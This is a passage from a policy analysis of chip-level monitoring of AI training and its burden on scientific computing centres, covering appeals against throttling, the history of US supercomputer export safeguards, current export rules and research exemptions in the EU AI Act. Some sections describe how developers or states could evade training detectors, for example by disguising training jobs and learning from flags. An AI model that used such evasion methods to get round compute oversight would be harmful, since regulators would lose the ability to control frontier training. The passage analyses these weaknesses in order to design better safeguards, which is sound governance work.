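Interim relief is a temporary order that protects the user until the appeal ends. The appeal body could apply the earlier test for throttling before review, with an updated estimate of how likely the restriction is to be correct. In the earlier example, careful review raises the share of correct restrictions from 3 to 38 percent. Keeping the chips slow would then be justified if running at full speed did at least 1.6 times as much harm as the slowdown.

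Conditions can reduce that harm. The appeal body might restore full speed if the centre kept the job's output on site, limited outside connections and saved the job's state every hour for an inspector. Most scientists could accept these conditions for a few weeks, and the conditions would make it much harder for a developer to move a partly trained model elsewhere.

#### A remedy for lost computing time

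If the protein simulation ran at a fifth of its speed for two weeks before the researchers won their appeal, they would lose about 68,800 chip-hours. Those hours would be worth about $138,000 at the $2 an hour that Baker and colleagues assume for an H100 in a different calculation. The regulator could tell the centre to give the researchers extra time, but on a full machine that time would come from other scientists. If the regulator instead paid for computing elsewhere, it would bear the cost itself and have a reason to avoid wrong flags.

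Compensation would not help a weather service that missed a storm because its forecasting job was restricted, so jobs like that need protection before a restriction takes effect. The remedy for a mistaken flag should also include correcting the detector or allowlist, or the same simulation may be flagged again the next day.

### Delay and evasion

The main objection to all these steps is that they give a violator time. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* includes a simple model of two rival states that helps to show when this matters. Let *U* be the value of winning an AI race compared with keeping an agreement, *D* the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and *P* the chance that the first state to cheat wins the race. Cheating doesn't pay if

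*U* × (1 − *D*) × *P* < 1.

With the paper's example values of *U* = 1.5 and *D* = 0.1, a state gains from cheating only if its chance of winning exceeds 74 percent. Fast detection keeps that chance closer to half. A single 15-day review would probably not raise it to 74 percent, but a series of such delays might. The result depends heavily on the assumed values. If *U* is 2, the threshold falls to about 56 percent, and even short delays become more dangerous.

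Slow procedures might also make rival states distrust the monitoring. Barnett expects distrustful states to demand full visibility into every workload or, as a last resort, to disconnect their chips and let foreign inspectors confirm it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) likewise treats complete shutdown as the reliable option when monitoring leaves doubt. In a shutdown, scientists would lose far more computing time than they would to an occasional wrong flag. This is a good reason to keep deadlines short and allow emergency suspensions, but it doesn't require throttling every flagged job immediately. Open scientific projects could also volunteer for direct inspection.

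If the regulator gives reasons for its flags, a developer could submit disguised training jobs, read the reasons for any flags and improve the disguise. Withholding reasons would only partly prevent this, because the developer would still learn from the throttling that a disguise had failed. The regulator could keep the detector's features and thresholds secret, send its broad reasons only to the centre concerned, and publish error rates for each type of simulation. It could also keep a record of flags across a user's projects, so that someone who repeatedly tested the detector would face a closer inspection each time.

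## Records of supercomputers licensed to foreign scientists, 1986 to 2006

The closest precedent for registering scientific centres and allowlisting their work comes from US export licensing. From the mid-1980s, American officials let some foreign scientists buy supercomputers on condition that they kept them in approved places and did not use them to design nuclear weapons or missiles. The records include how long scientists waited, what conditions they had to accept and how often anyone checked compliance. They contain no rate of wrong flags, because the machines had no detectors for AI training.

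### A Cray for the monsoon

India wanted an American supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. It could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. Less powerful computers took more than 150 hours, by which time six of the ten days had passed. But a supercomputer could also help design nuclear weapons, and India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974. American officials also feared that the technology would reach the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier.

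In December 1986, after a year of deadlock, negotiators reached a tentative agreement on safeguards. Its terms were secret, but the United States had reportedly dropped its demands that Americans operate the computer and be allowed to inspect it without warning. India regarded both demands as infringing its sovereignty.

India asked for a Cray XMP-24, which had two processors. In October 1987 the United States approved only the single-processor XMP-14, in a deal worth $20 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. A member of India's parliament asked why the country was accepting an inferior machine. A foreign-affairs minister, who had an obvious reason to defend the purchase, replied in writing that the XMP-14 met India's needs and used the same kind of processor as the XMP-24 (Rajya Sabha, *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S.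 A*, 1987). He added that the two governments would consult regularly so that later sales could keep pace with technology.

India's National Centre for Medium Range Weather Forecasting (NCMRWF) dedicated the computer on 25 March 1989, more than two years after the tentative agreement on safeguards. *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996) reports that the United States kept the computer under direct American security until 1994 and barred its use for space and nuclear research, but doesn't describe the security arrangements. The usual arrangements for exported supercomputers could include guards, logs of who used the machine and software that monitored its programs, according to *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1994), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited government agencies for the US Congress.

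The limit on what the weather computer could be used for seems to have held at least once. In May 1992 the *Times of India* reported that aeronautical engineers had been turned away when they tried to use it for "urgent calculations" on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993), a Washington Post article reposted on a Cray history website, describes the incident. The Indian press blamed "American highhandedness", while Cray's officials cited the story as proof that safeguards worked.

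The flag was correct because the engineers wanted to do work that the licence forbade. The incident is a fairly easy test of a purpose limit, because they apparently did not hide what they wanted to calculate. A forecaster with a valid account who disguised missile calculations as weather research would have been much harder to stop.

### The Cray that never left the factory

The second sale fell through. In about 1990 Cray built a $10 million supercomputer for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. Bush administration officials then spent two years arguing over how to prevent its use for nuclear weapons and missiles, and India gave up in December 1992. Auerbach reported that three months later the machine was still on Cray's factory floor in Wisconsin, where staff used it to test replacement parts. Its technology was 11 years old and Cray could not find another buyer.

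India had meanwhile spent $10 million developing its own supercomputer, the Param, which linked up to 256 small, readily available computers. A Param cost $350,000, and the latest model was 28 times as powerful as the undelivered Cray. India could use it for nuclear research without anyone's permission, and could sell it to countries the United States would have refused to supply.

Willard Workman of the US Chamber of Commerce called the affair "a horror story" for American business and nonproliferation. He said the delay had lost Cray a customer, created a competitor and ended American control over how India used its computers. Gary Milhollin, director of the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research and advocacy group, thought the affair vindicated the policy. He argued that if India had to build its own machine, the United States had succeeded in making a Cray hard to get,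 and that a country's ability to make an inferior weapon was no reason to sell it a better one.

Some later evidence supports Milhollin's view that the substitute was inferior. An engineer who had helped adapt the weather centre's forecasting program for the Param told Martin and Raghuram that the results were inexact and the performance unstable. However, he had since joined Cray's parent company, and the head of the organisation that developed the Param insisted that it had met the benchmarks. But even the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, which had built its own supercomputer for strategic work, was planning to buy a Cray in 1996.

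It is less clear that withholding the Cray slowed weapons development much. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) summarises a US Energy Department study which found that a new nuclear state would probably build simple weapons, for which personal computers are adequate. According to the same study, India could make better use of faster computers after May 1998, when its nuclear tests provided new data. A restriction that achieved little in 1992 might therefore have become more useful later.

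The outcome was bad for the scientists in Bangalore on either reading. The government failed to settle the conditions under which they could do their research, though it never decided that the research was dangerous. A prompt refusal would have let them look elsewhere sooner. A scheme for registering scientific centres could avoid such delays by giving the regulator a deadline and specifying what happens if the regulator misses it, such as a provisional registration with extra inspections. Otherwise some centres may turn to unmonitored hardware, as India did.

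### What the standard safeguard plan required

Over time, the conditions for exported supercomputers became a standard document, the security safeguard plan, which the organisation that would run the computer had to sign. The table summarises the version in *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that licenses such exports. It also lists the nearest equivalents in the proposals for AI chips.

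| Condition | Who carried it out | Nearest equivalent for AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the computer in a secure building, and do not move or upgrade it without permission | The centre | Registered facility |
| Run only approved activities, with no work on missiles or on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | The centre | Declared workloads |
| Inspect programs when necessary and remove any that break the conditions | The centre's security staff | Code review |
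| Approve users, control their passwords and shut out anyone who breaks the conditions | The centre's security staff | Identity checks |
| Keep usage logs for at least two years | The centre's security staff | Job records |
| Give remote users access only with American permission | The centre and the bureau | Limits on outside connections |
| Admit inspectors at short notice and let them examine programs, logs and users | The centre and US officials | Confidential inspection |

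The plan combined a registered facility with declared workloads. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Sample of a "Standard" Security Safeguard Plan (SSP)*, an imaginary company in Atlantis declares one server with 16 processors, at one address, for "underwater weather forecasting". Both the place and the purpose had to match, so the company couldn't move the server to another site, even to forecast weather, or use it in the approved building to design a missile.

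Declaring a purpose is much easier for scientists than declaring a program. Forecasters could presumably correct an error in their code without new approval, whereas an allowlist based on file hashes would require it. But someone has to judge whether each program serves the declared purpose. The plan left this mostly to the centre's own staff, and no chip supplied a signed record to check their judgement against.

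The rule on remote use covered only "computational access", meaning the ability to create, load or run a program. Retrieving stored data did not count, so a colleague abroad could download the results of a simulation without American permission but needed permission to start a new one. A chip-monitoring scheme could make the same distinction and exempt most users of a centre's data.

Citizens of Cuba, Iran, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria needed prior American approval to use the computer, whatever they wanted to calculate. This would have included an Iranian student studying ocean currents at an Indian university. The standard plan included no appeal process for researchers whose programs or passwords the security staff had removed.

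### Why universities faced closer scrutiny

The Bureau of Industry and Security warned exporters in its *General Policy and Processing Guidance* that universities, research institutions and military users would "undergo closer scrutiny than most other end users". The guidance dates from 2001 or later and was still on the Bureau's website in August 2009.

About 90 percent of licences for Tier 3 countries carried the standard plan. Tier 3 was a US category of roughly 50 countries, including China, India, Israel and Russia. The bureau did not publish a separate figure for universities, but its guidance suggests that they often faced more paperwork. Most commercial buyers only had to sign the plan themselves, but a university in a Tier 3 country would most likely also have needed its government to certify it. The university had to deliver the signed plan to a government agency, which certified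 it and passed it to the US embassy. The embassy then forwarded it to the licensing officer in Washington. The exporter could explain the process but was not allowed to handle the document.

Remote users could add further steps, because each site where they could run any program they liked might need its own signed addendum. A university whose computer served ten other campuses could need ten addenda, while a large company whose branches could run only its accounting software needed a single plan for all of them. The bureau was more worried about people who wrote their own programs, as scientists routinely do.

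Some universities also had links to weapons programmes. In 1989 the United States denied Cray a licence to sell a supercomputer to the Technion in Israel because of the university's research, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*. A study for the Pentagon had found that the Technion was helping to design a re-entry vehicle for Israel's nuclear missiles. The Wisconsin Project, which campaigned against such exports, opposed a sale to the University of São Paulo on similar grounds in *Designing the Third World Bomb*. It warned that staff who worked on a secret nuclear programme on the university's campus could run bomb designs on the new computer.

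Sharing a computer makes these links harder to contain. A speaker at a U.S. Senate hearing complained that the Chinese Academy of Sciences had an American supercomputer and offered it to "all the major scientific and technological institutes across China". The speaker said some of those institutes were surely developing weapons. Scientific centres serve many institutions, so an exemption based on a centre's reputation covers users the regulator has never examined.

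### Applications that ended without a decision

The United States seldom refused a licence outright. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) covers sales of high-performance computers to countries of concern from early 1998 to March 1999. Exporters could ship the less powerful machines ten days after notifying the Commerce Department, unless an agency objected. Agencies allowed 828 of the 938 sales proposed this way and required licence applications for 101. The other nine notifications were incomplete. Exporters also applied directly for 146 licences.

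| Type of application | Approved | Denied | Returned without action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required after an agency objected | 16 | 6 | 79 |
| Submitted directly | 53 | 9 | 84 |
| Total | 69 | 15 | 163 |

Two-thirds of the applications were returned without a decision. Some buyers had cancelled their orders or chosen a slower computer, but others had missed a 30-day deadline for providing further information, often about remote users. If agencies had demanded a licence, returning the application blocked the sale. The Commerce Department had no system for tracking resubmissions, and GAO did not report results for scientific buyers separately. Counting only refusals would include 15 applications and omit the 163 returned without a decision.

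Changing the threshold spared many more buyers from needing a licence than exemptions did. An expert subpanel report in the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) described controls on fast computers as "rigorous and cumbersome" and said that technical progress had made fixed thresholds obsolete. In 1996 the United States removed the licence requirement for most sales. Approved licences for high-performance computers fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997, though GAO cautioned that the new thresholds might not account for the whole fall.

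In April 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) replaced its measure of computer speed. The old formula gave credit for calculations with short numbers, which cheap processors had become good at. The new one counted only double-precision arithmetic, the kind that many scientific simulations use:

adjusted peak performance = weight × peak double-precision speed.

The 2006 formula gave a weight of 0.9 to vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers, and 0.3 to others. The control level was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second, or about 0.83 trillion actual operations per second for a vector machine and 2.5 trillion for other types. A measure like this concentrates the burden on scientific computers. A measure aimed at AI training would have to give more weight to low-precision arithmetic, which the 2006 formula ignored.

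The same rule abolished the regulations' separate section on high-performance computers and moved the safeguard plan to a supplement on licence applications. An August 2026 copy of the Export Administration Regulations still requires a safeguard plan with licence applications for high-performance computers bound for Tier 3 countries.

### What the inspectors checked

The safeguard plans gave American officials broad powers of inspection, which they hardly used. State Department officials told GAO in 1994 that the government had verified compliance with a supercomputer plan in only one case, in India, after allegations of tampering. The government found no conclusive evidence but still revised the security measures. GAO does not identify the computer or say whether its users lost any time. Tightening security after an inconclusive finding seems reasonable, and much gentler than shutting the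 machine down.

By 1998 the Commerce Department was not reading usage logs, and it may never have done so. Its officials told GAO that they had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring, and that exporters were ultimately responsible for checking compliance with the plans. This left supervision to companies that wanted to sell more computers to the same customers.

The department did make post-shipment checks, in which officials visited a computer after delivery. Congress made these compulsory for fast computers sent to countries of concern after November 1997. In the first year, officials completed checks on 104 of the 390 such computers that exporters reported. GAO's figures show a very large gap between China and the other countries.

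| Destination | Computers exported | Checks completed | Share checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51% |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64% |
| India | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| Other countries | 55 | 20 | 36% |

China did not allow checks until June 1998, and then allowed them only for sales that had a certificate, which exporters were not yet required to obtain. A domestic regulator could insist on access, but a regulator monitoring chips under an international agreement might well face the same problem.

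All 104 completed checks were favourable, but the checks could not reliably detect misuse. If ten of the 390 computers had been misused, reliable checks on 104 chosen at random would have had about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. The actual selection was far from random, and the checks mainly established where a computer was. Experts from the Energy Department's laboratories told GAO that a user could easily conceal what a computer was doing, and that the visiting officials had no computer-specific training. Finding out how a computer was being used would have required costly and intrusive analysis of its internal data. A visit was therefore little trouble for a scientific centre, but it did little to show that the centre had not misused its computer.

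Checks on exports in general had similar weaknesses a few years later. GAO's *Export Controls* (2004) covered all goods with both civilian and military uses, including computers. Officials had checked 428 of the 7,680 licences for countries of concern between 2000 and 2002, or about 6 percent. They rated 82 percent of the checks favourable, including 62 in which no agent had seen the item. Nearly all the licences carried conditions, but only five of the 25 companies that GAO visited had a copy of them. Users can't follow conditions they haven't seen, so a registered scientific centre would need its terms in writing and would have to pass them on to its researchers.

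About two-thirds of the agents who answered GAO's survey said compliance was easy to assess for computers. That is hard to reconcile with what the laboratory experts had said in 1998. The agents may have been thinking of conditions they could see, such as whether the owner had moved or upgraded the machine.

### When civilian users were not what they seemed

The clearest case of a false scientific declaration came to light because the buyer admitted it. Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy had said that it wanted American supercomputers for environmental modelling. The minister, Victor Mikhaylov, then wrote to the US energy secretary that one of them would help to "confirm the reliability" of Russia's nuclear arsenal, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Says “No” to Supercomputers for Russia’s Nuclear Weapon Labs*. The United States refused the sale. The size of the order could not have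 exposed the false claim, because environmental models and weapons simulations both need very fast computers.

The ministry obtained American computers despite the refusal. *U.S. Investigating Computer Exports To Russian Nuclear Weapons Labs* (Diamond, 1997) describes Mikhaylov's announcement in January 1997 that it had acquired five. Under rules relaxed in 1996, exporters could sell moderately fast machines to civilian buyers without a licence, and were responsible for judging whether a buyer was civilian. GAO later reported that 17 computers had gone illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. In 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 export violations and paid a fine of $8.5 million. By then Congress had required exporters to notify the government before such sales, because officials might know things about a buyer that a company did not.

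Resale was another way around the controls. During a check still unfinished when GAO reported in 1999, officials found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user. An ordinary visit could catch this kind of violation because the computers were no longer where they should have been.

Visits were much less useful when the buyer itself was the problem. In May 1989 American embassy staff toured an Iraqi state factory that wanted to import a machine tool, saw where the tool would go and reported that the factory was a reliable recipient. After the Gulf War, United Nations inspectors found that the factory had been a primary contributor to Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. GAO also counted 23 American licences to export computer equipment to organisations in the same programme. When officials approved the licences, they had identified only one of these organisations,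 the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission, as a nuclear risk.

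## What current US export rules offer scientific computing centres

US export rules partly determine which foreign scientific centres can buy advanced chips, and they already include several safeguards that a monitoring scheme might copy. Officials can approve a data centre in advance, answer questions about doubtful cases and reconsider their decisions. For a time, the rules also exempted small orders from licensing. But the supercomputer rule has no exception for scientific use.

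### How the supercomputer rule works

The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the rule in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) and revised it in 2023 under the same main title. The rule is now part of section 744.23 of the Export Administration Regulations, *“Supercomputer,” “Advanced-Node Integrated Circuits,” and Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment End Use Controls*.

The Bureau defines a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops in double precision (64-bit numbers) or 200 petaflops in single precision (32-bit numbers), within a space of 41,600 cubic feet. A petaflop is 10^15 operations per second. The space is equivalent to 400 racks of the Bureau's example size, and it can include the gaps between racks and the floors above and below.

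An Nvidia H100 can in theory perform about 67 trillion double-precision operations per second, so about 1,500 of them meet the definition of a supercomputer. A centre could avoid the definition by spreading the chips out, but it would have to put fewer than four in each rack-sized space. The protein simulation described earlier uses 256 chips, far too few to meet the definition, but if it ran on part of a 2,000-chip machine, the whole machine would still meet it.

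The supercomputer rule covers machines in Macau or any country in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, Russia and Iran. An exporter needs a licence to supply certain chips, computers and components if it knows they will help to build, install, operate, maintain or repair such a machine. Even a replacement part for an old supercomputer may need a licence. The rule does not list the category for the most advanced AI chips because another rule requires a licence to send those chips to the same countries, whatever machine they go into.

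Companies can often export goods without applying for a licence if they meet the terms of a licence exception, but Section 744.23 rules this out for supercomputers. Officials reviewing an application consider the level of technology, the customers, their compliance plans and whether a contract already exists. They start from a presumption of denial if the destination is Macau or a D:5 country, or if the user has its headquarters there. They start from a presumption of approval if the user has its headquarters in the United States or certain friendly countries, and no organisation based in Macau or a D:5 country holds a majority stake in it.

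The table applies the supercomputer clause to five hypothetical machines. Other export rules might also apply to them.

| Machine | Treatment |
|---|---|
| A 120-petaflop (double-precision) machine in China that runs climate models for a Chinese university | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| The same machine, training a chatbot | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| The same machine in China, running climate models for a German company with no Chinese owners | Licence needed, presumption of approval |
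| The same machine in Germany | No licence needed under this clause |
| A machine half as fast in China | No licence needed under this clause |

The Bureau calls this an end-use control, but the "use" is building or running a supercomputer. Whether the exporter needs a licence does not depend on what the supercomputer calculates. In its note to the definition, the Bureau mentions that such machines do "scientific and engineering work", so it knew the rule would cover science.

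Under this approach, officials can work out a machine's peak speed from its parts list, so they cannot mistake a climate model for a training run, as they could with a training detector. A Chinese climate institute could still complain that the rule is too broad.

The definition also restricts scientific hardware more than AI hardware, because it ignores the 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic that most AI training uses. If Nvidia removed the H100's double-precision circuits, a buyer could install about 3,000 of the modified chips before reaching the single-precision limit. They would be just as good for most AI training but much less useful for climate models.

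The rule allows case-by-case review if a foreign product does the same job and does not need a US licence. As with India's home-built Param, refusing a licence achieves less when the buyer has an alternative. A scientific centre would have to find that alternative before applying, and the application could still fail.

### Changes to the rules in 2026

The Bureau amended section 744.23 in January 2026 but left the supercomputer clause alone. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China and Macau of Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. Chinese universities may benefit, but the conditions suit large companies better:

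- Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of the number shipped to US customers. A university could therefore miss out because companies had ordered first.
- The application must list remote users in China and seven other places. For a Chinese university, that could mean nearly everyone who logs in from off campus.
- The buyer must vet its customers and have adequate physical security.
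- An independent US laboratory must test a sample of the chips. It confirms their performance, not what they will run.

The Bureau expects about 100 more licence applications a year as a result. It estimates that the standard application takes 29.7 minutes, but gathering the evidence for these conditions would surely take much longer.

The amendment could also leave a university with chips it can't fully use. Officials might approve 1,500 H200s after case-by-case review, then apply a presumption of denial to the ordinary processors needed to run them as a single supercomputer.

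Section 744.24, the November 2026 rule on data centres' customers mentioned earlier, requires a licence for advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to customers based in Macau or a D:5 country. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. According to Morrison Foerster, linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by splitting the chips between sites.

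A scientific centre in Singapore could cross the threshold by giving a Chinese institute 800 H200s for climate research. Whether the institute counts as a customer depends on the rule's wording. Morrison Foerster describes the customers as "companies", while the law firm Wiley Rein, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), uses the broader word "entity".

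The rule also contains what Morrison Foerster calls a "commercial recommender exception", apparently for programs that choose which videos or products to show people. This would exempt a type of workload, which the supercomputer clause does not do. Scientific organisations that want their own exemption could cite it as a precedent, and they have until 19 January 2027 to comment on the rule.

The same rule added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying users headquartered in the US. A Brazilian weather service might therefore need a licence for chips that an American company could install in Brazil without one.

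### Validated end users

The validated end-user programme is the closest thing in US export law to a registered-facility exemption. An organisation undergoes one detailed review, and exporters can then send it specified products without applying for a licence each time. In October 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security opened the programme to data centres in certain countries. These centres must meet strict physical security and cybersecurity standards before approval, according to *Export License Exception Expanded* by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

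A committee of officials from several departments decides who qualifies. It considers whether the applicant does civilian work, has obeyed export rules and can meet the programme's conditions. Approved organisations must keep records, submit reports and admit American inspectors. The old security safeguard plans imposed similar duties, but validation can cover many purchases.

This makes validation more valuable to a cloud company than to most scientific centres. A company that buys chips every month can spread the work of the review over many orders. A university that replaces its supercomputer every five years might find a single licence application easier, even if it took longer than a cloud company would tolerate. A university centre's users also change every term, so keeping its user information current would take more work.

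Validation only makes chips easier to obtain, and it wouldn't stop a training detector from flagging a simulation run on them. A monitoring scheme could still reuse the validation review, since a regulator that had already inspected a centre's security and user records would have less to check before registering the centre.

Validated status can also end because policy changes. In August 2025 the Bureau announced that Chinese factories owned by Samsung and SK Hynix would lose theirs. It accused neither company of breaking the conditions and gave both 120 days' notice. A scientific centre that lost its registration would need a grace period at least that long and a way to keep long simulations running while it applied for other permission.

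### The short life of the small-order exception

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closer to helping ordinary scientific buyers. It required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere, but its exception for "low processing performance" allowed exports of limited amounts of computing power to any country outside the arms-embargoed group. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the exception and two new types of validated data centre.

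The limit was 26.9 million units of total processing performance per recipient per year, or about 1,700 H100s. The Biden administration said that most chip orders fell below it, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organisations. A buyer did not have to prove it was one of these institutions. The 256 chips for the protein simulation would have been well below the limit, whether the buyer was a chemistry department or a small AI company.

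Like the site-size exemptions, this one carried some risk. At the per-chip rate assumed earlier, 1,700 chips could perform 10^25 operations in about 170 days but would need nearly five years to reach 10^26. A developer who wanted to reach 10^26 sooner would have had to buy through several front companies or accumulate several years' allowances.

Most of the rule's requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. The exception went largely untested because small buyers no longer faced enforcement of the licence requirement it would have spared them.

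The rule nonetheless remained law. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office concluded that the announcement was a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury warned exporters that they might still face some legal risk, because the government has five years to pursue violations. The Bureau rescinded most of the diffusion rule in November 2026. It removed several licence exceptions and kept one for chip manufacturing, so the exception for small orders is almost certainly gone.

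The episode lasted 22 months, less than half the life of a typical supercomputer. If an exemption from chip monitoring changed as quickly, a centre might design a machine to qualify, then lose the exemption before finishing the installation. A regulator could prevent this by letting existing machines keep their status for several years. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes a weaker version of this protection. When the Bureau confirmed in May 2026 that Chinese-owned organisations abroad still needed licences for advanced chips, it allowed genuine data centre operators to keep using and servicing the chips they already had "until further notice".

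### How a centre can ask or object

Scientists would normally start with their institution's export office. Berkeley Lab, a US government research laboratory, tells its staff to contact its export office about work with advanced chips or supercomputer components that involves China or certain other countries. It also tells them to screen collaborators against lists of restricted parties and watch for warning signs. These steps add paperwork to some international projects even when nobody needs a licence.

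An exporter unsure whether a planned transaction needs a licence can ask the Bureau for an advisory opinion. If chips were monitored, a centre could similarly ask, before running a new simulation, whether it counts as restricted training. A clear answer could save the centre months of work on a machine or program it would not be allowed to use.

But the Bureau can change its advice. In January 2009, and again in 2014, it advised that selling remote computing power was not subject to the export regulations. Data centres could rely on that position until the November 2026 rule narrowed it. Those that already provide large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies must now obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster says the rule also makes contestable claims about whether some earlier arrangements were legal. An advisory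 opinion on a scientific workload would protect a centre better if it covered all the work the centre did before the Bureau withdrew the opinion.

Under section 744.23, the Bureau can also act on its own initiative and tell a particular exporter that a shipment needs a licence because of an "unacceptable risk" that the goods will end up in a prohibited supercomputer or another restricted use. Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration can issue or authorise such a notice. If officials give it orally, a signed version must follow within two working days.

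A chip-monitoring scheme could use both protections, so that a centre would know who had ordered a restriction and have a written record to challenge. But the notice provision doesn't require the Bureau to explain its evidence or hear from the centre that was expecting the chips. An exporter also can't take the lack of a notice as permission to export, because the licence requirement applies whether or not the Bureau sends one.

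An exporter that receives a notice can apply for a licence and explain what the machine is for. Section 744.23 doesn't list scientific purpose as a factor, though officials might consider it when they assess the customer. An application for a supercomputer at a Chinese university would have to overcome the presumption of denial.

Part 756 of the regulations allows a person "directly and adversely affected" by a decision to appeal to the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who heads the Bureau, so no independent body hears the appeal. Appellants also cannot challenge the regulations themselves. An exporter could argue that officials had miscalculated a machine's speed, but not that the definition should exclude climate research.

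### The Chip Security Act and the defence bill

The Chip Security Act would add checks after the chips reach their buyer. Its supporters want to stop smuggling. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced AI chips may have been smuggled to China in 2024 and 2025. Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reports that lawmakers moved in July 2026 to put three China-related export measures into the annual defence bill. The text of that bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. The bill would tighten restrictions on chip exports to China, according to *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026) by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, but it still needs the approval of Congress and the president's signature.

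The version of the Act that a House committee approved in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced chips. This could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. The options include site inspections, company statements and signals that show a chip's approximate location, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the Act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them.

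Although these checks don't cover what a chip is running, officials could still wrongly suspect a scientific centre of diverting its chips. Some laboratories keep sensitive machines off the internet, so a chip that is where it should be might fail to send its signal. An inspection would resolve the suspicion, and the committee's text allows inspections as an alternative. But Rehman notes that the Commerce Department would choose the method, so the centre might not be able to insist on an inspection.

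The consequences of a failed check matter as much as the method of checking. The committee's central requirement is to verify whether anyone has diverted a chip, which doesn't involve slowing or disabling it. However, the definition of a chip security mechanism is broad enough that a manufacturer might meet it with a device that could also slow or disable the chip.

Scientific users would be safer if the rules explicitly banned disabling a chip solely because it had missed a location check. They would also need notice of the missed check and time to show where the chip was. A dated inspection record could serve as proof for a machine without an outside connection, and its simulations could continue until an inspector arrived.

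## Research exemptions in the EU AI Act and New York's RAISE Act

US export rules make no exception for scientific supercomputers, but two laws that regulate AI directly exempt research. The European Union's AI Act bases its exemption on a model's purpose and whether its developer has released it. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act exempts colleges. Neither law involves monitoring chips, and a conventional protein simulation should need no exemption from either because it contains no AI model. The exemptions matter to scientists who train models, such as those at the climate institute with its weather network.

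### The two exclusions in the EU Act

Most of the EU AI Act's duties fall on providers, the people or organisations that develop an AI model or system and then release it or put it to use. A system is a model combined with whatever people need to use it, such as an interface. Two events trigger the duties. "Placing on the market" is the first supply of a model or system in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. "Putting into service" is the supply of a system for its first use, including use by the organisation that made it.

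Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models, along with their output, from the EU AI Act if their makers developed them and put them into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". AGORA, an archive of AI laws, reproduces the provision in full. Article 2(8) exempts the activities of researching, testing and developing any AI systems or models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". A company designing a product can therefore rely on Article 2(8) until release, while Article 2(6) can protect a scientific model for as long as people use it only for science.

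Recital 25, an explanatory passage that AI Act Explorer reproduces, sets some limits on the research exemption. Recitals are not binding, but courts use them to interpret a law. If exempt research leads to a system that someone releases or puts into service, the Act can apply to that system. Separate rules cover tests under real-world conditions. An ordinary AI system stays within the Act even when scientists use it for research, so a commercial chatbot isn't exempt when a chemistry department uses it to study molecules.

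### One university model, three uses

Suppose a university uses 5 × 10^23 operations to train a language model on scientific papers, and the model can write about many subjects. Article 2(8) applies during training. When staff start using the model in the laboratory, Article 2(6) applies if they built it for research and use it for nothing else. If the admissions office began using it to rank applicants, scientific research would no longer be its sole purpose. That use would also fall under education, one of the areas where the Act treats some AI systems as high-risk.

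If the university publishes the same model alongside a paper, it would lose the protection of Article 2(8), because the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) list a first upload to a public repository as an example of placing a model on the market. Whether Article 2(6) still applies is disputed, partly because it mentions putting a model into service but not placing it on the market.

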